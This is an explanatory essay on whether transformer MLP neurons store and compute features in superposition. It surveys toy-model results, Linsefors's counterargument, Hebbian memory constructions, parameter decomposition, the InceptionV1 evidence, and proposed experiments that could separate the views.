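The superposition hypothesis implies that we often can't learn anything by reading a single neuron, in which case counting the neurons active on each token isn't useful. Suppose an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons holds 100,000 features in nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron then helps represent many features, and most features involve many neurons. Someone who read a description of every neuron would still miss most of what the layer computes. A wider layer wouldn't help if training added features in proportion to the extra neurons.

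### Two features in one dimension

Small networks do learn such packings, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated. They made artificial data so that they knew the true features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. A feature is absent with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

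$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

When all 20 features were always present, the network used its five dimensions to represent the five most important features and did not represent the other 15. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never represented features with overlapping directions.

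The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can reserve the dimension for the first feature, or it can use $W = (1, -1)$ and store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. With these weights, if the feature strengths are 0.8 and 0, then $h = 0.8$. The readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, then $h = 0.2$ and the network reconstructs them as 0.2 and 0.

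The cost of such errors depends on the chance $p$ that each feature is present. Without a bias, sharing has an average loss of $p^2/3$. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average has a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$:

| Chance that each feature is present | Loss from ignoring one feature | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
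| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

When a network stores five features in two dimensions, and each feature is present 5% of the time, the features' directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if each direction has length 1, a feature at full strength causes a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The network learns a slightly negative bias to cut off these readings, and longer directions to compensate for the bias.

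When Elhage and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions, the network learned twice as many features. If MLP layers behave the same way, neurons in a larger model will mix features as much as those in a small one.

In theory, a layer can store many more features than it has neurons if few of them are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, roughly $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough for a linear readout to recover them. Increasing $m$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of neurons, while doubling $k$ quadruples it.

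Elhage and colleagues warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main toy model also applies its ReLU only to the output, not to the compressed vector $h$. This makes $h$ more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons, so the best-known demonstration of superposition is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

### Storing features and computing with them

MLP neurons compute as well as store information, because each applies a nonlinear function. A network computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to calculate absolute values, and found that the networks could hold several of these small circuits in superposition.

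Another toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Without sharing neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the functions and ignore the others, and the trained model did better than that. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the gain to an accident of the design. The model's noisy residual stream mixed the inputs together, which in effect changed the target from $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to

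$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where $M$ is an unintended mixing matrix. The neurons lowered the loss by fitting $Mx$. The gain grew with the size of $M$ and vanished without it.

Other researchers later got a version of this network to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalizes ignoring a function completely. Each of the 100 inputs then had its own combination of five to seven neurons. With ordinary squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, depending on the objective. Language models are trained on neither objective, so the toy results don't settle what their neurons do.

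Networks also have much less room for computing in superposition than for storing features. If each circuit needs $d \times d$ independent weights, a layer with $D \times D$ weights can hold at most about $(D/d)^2$ circuits before it runs out of weights. With $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, the limit is 10,000 circuits, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. Superposition could still be very useful for computation, but this limit grows only with the square of the width, while the number of storable features can grow exponentially.

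### Linsefors's argument from noise

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (November 2026), Linda Linsefors argues that we should expect something like superposition in a typical transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

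One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition throughout a network would cause too much interference. In the toy model of storage, interference affects only the final reconstruction, but in a deep network, each layer computes on the errors of earlier layers. A circuit that isn't in use adds no signal, but interference can still pass through its weights into circuits that are in use. Thresholds that remove small values, like the negative bias in the pentagon, would reduce the noise. But they also use capacity, and she thinks they are probably not worth it.

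She also sees much more need for compression in the residual stream than in the MLP hidden layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and 458,752 MLP neurons write to it, or 112 per dimension. The attention heads write to it too. Each hidden layer is 3.5 times as wide as the stream and only has to hold its values until the down projection.

Anthropic's researchers have also studied the effects of crowding in the stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections they calculated between learned features went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study such "interference weights", connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. This fits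 Linsefors's view of the stream, but Turner and colleagues disagree with Linsefors about the MLP layer, because they also treat the neurons themselves as polysemantic.

### More facts than neurons

The usual objection to Linsefors's view is that language models know more facts than they have neurons. Linsefors does not think this requires superposition.

A layer can identify far more things than it has neurons by combining neurons with simple meanings. Suppose there are 10,000 people, one for every pairing of 100 countries with 100 professions. A model could have one neuron per country and one per profession, each adding 1 to the logits of everyone it fits. When the "Japan" and "chemist" neurons are active, the Japanese chemist's logit rises by 2 and nobody else's rises by more than 1. If each person counts as a feature, the layer stores 10,000 features with only 200 neurons, and every neuron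 is still easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in real models, where the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts.

Arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, don't have shared properties like these. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, showed that an MLP can store facts without any training, by calculating suitable weights directly. A Hebbian memory is an old kind of network whose weights are a sum with one term for each stored association. If $\phi(k_i)$ is the pattern of activations for question $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector for its answer, a simple version responds to an input $x$ with

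$$y(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

When different questions produce nearly perpendicular patterns, the right answer dominates the sum.

The construction by Garcia and colleagues needs on the order of $F \log F$ parameters to store $F$ facts, which is the best possible rate. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm in base 2, a million facts would take about 20 million parameters. About 1,600 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have that many parameters in total, since each neuron has three weight vectors of length 4,096. That would be about 600 facts per neuron. The number of weights is therefore a better guide than the number of neurons to how many facts a model can hold, and knowing more facts than it has neurons doesn't establish that a model uses superposition.

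But this kind of memory would make neurons hard to interpret one at a time, because each would contribute to many unrelated facts that a short description could not cover. The construction shows that an MLP can store facts this way, but not that trained MLPs do. Still, earlier experiments found that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate, which is a good reason to doubt that all their facts are arranged as neatly as the countries and professions.

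### Splitting the weights into parts

Linsefors's most direct evidence comes from parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can represent computation in superposition if the model uses it. For example, a matrix with two rows can have three parts:

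$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part contributes nothing on the input $(1,-1)$, because it reads the sum of the two numbers, which is zero. The third part contributes nothing on $(1,0)$, so each of these inputs uses only two of the three parts.

To find out which parts matter, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to give each part an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. The training objective pushes these values down, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when the researchers remove unimportant parts, fully or partially and in any combination. An automatic search looks for the most damaging combination. Without these tests, parts that matter could look unimportant because their effects cancel. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another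 subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3. Drori's results with weight-sparse transformers raised a similar worry about pruning. A leftover term, which training keeps small, makes the parts add up exactly to the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features and gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The researchers also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons.

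Linsefors, a co-author of the paper, points out that the method found fewer live parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons computed many features in superposition, we would expect more live parts than neurons. The model's small size arguably makes the result more impressive, because a smaller model has less room for features and so more reason to use superposition.

But the count depends on the method. Training rewards explanations that use few parts, so it could merge rare computations or leave them out. Having fewer parts than neurons also doesn't make the neurons readable. A layer of 100 neurons might have 60 parts that each use several neurons. Nothing would then be in superposition, but individual neurons would still be mixtures of parts.

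The decomposed model also has only 67 million parameters, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire studied for its neuron paper, has 35 billion. Earlier versions of parameter decomposition had not reached a full language model. Storing each component as a complete set of weights would take as much memory as the model itself, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues use such simple parts. These parts can still require more storage than the original weights. One matrix in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 by 14,336 weights, and splitting it into as many parts as the layer has neurons would take 4.5 times as many numbers as the matrix contains. The researchers would also have to train the network that predicts importance and repeatedly search for damaging combinations.

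### InceptionV1 reconsidered

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped collect that evidence, now thinks he and his colleagues misinterpreted it.

Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak interpretability tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The retrained model had the same size and training data, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable. If he is right, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones seemed uninterpretable, because the retrained model had no more of them.

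That result may depend on the task. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels and the model sorts images into about 1,000 classes, so it has about one channel per class. A language model has to represent far more concepts. Cammarata's other experiments partly address this concern. He trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

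Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the model was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing in the model reads that combination. He says this was the only such circuit he saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right shape.

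SAE results complicate Cammarata's account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the model's early layers found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. The extra curve detectors could be evidence of superposition, but a curve at 22 degrees might just activate two neurons that prefer 0 and 45 degrees, and an SAE could learn that regular combination as a separate feature. The split neurons are harder to explain this way. Cammarata's improvements are mainly in the late layers, so they don't rule out superposition in the early ones.

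### Tests that could separate the two views

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This makes neurons easier to use, but it doesn't settle the dispute over superposition. Superposition predicts the same result, since features that share neurons should seldom occur together.

Researchers could learn more by creating inputs in which features that rarely occur together are both present. When two features were active at strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the toy model with one dimension reconstructed them as 0.2 and 0. If a language model's neurons hold two unrelated features in superposition, text that contains both should cause errors that researchers can predict from the weights. Such errors would be hard to explain if each neuron had one meaning. Their absence would be weaker evidence against superposition, because other neurons might correct them.

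Retraining the same model from different random weights would test whether the groupings are arbitrary. If neurons combine features only because those features don't interfere, many arrangements should work almost equally well, and different runs should produce different combinations. If Cammarata's account of recursive generalisation is right, neurons should group related things each time, even if the exact groups vary. A second test would be to train language models of several widths on the same text. Under superposition, narrower layers should have more unrelated combinations, whereas Cammarata's image experiments suggest they would have broader but still coherent categories.

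A convincing replacement for the car circuit would be strong evidence for superposition. It would need a feature stored across several neurons with unrelated meanings, and later weights that use that particular combination of neurons. Disrupting the combination should damage the feature but leave the neurons' other functions largely intact.

Error correction should also be detectable. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference without suppressing real features. A small perturbation in a random direction should therefore change its output less than one of the same size along a feature direction. Experiments on language models have found this difference in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition anyway. Repeating them on MLP activations would test the disputed part of her claim.

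Parameter decomposition could test the same claim in larger models. If a well-trained model had more live MLP parts than neurons, and researchers confirmed that the parts were not duplicates, Linsefors would lose her most direct evidence. If the number of live parts stayed below the number of neurons as models grew, it would be much harder to argue that MLP layers compute in superposition, though researchers would still have to check whether each part matched a single neuron.
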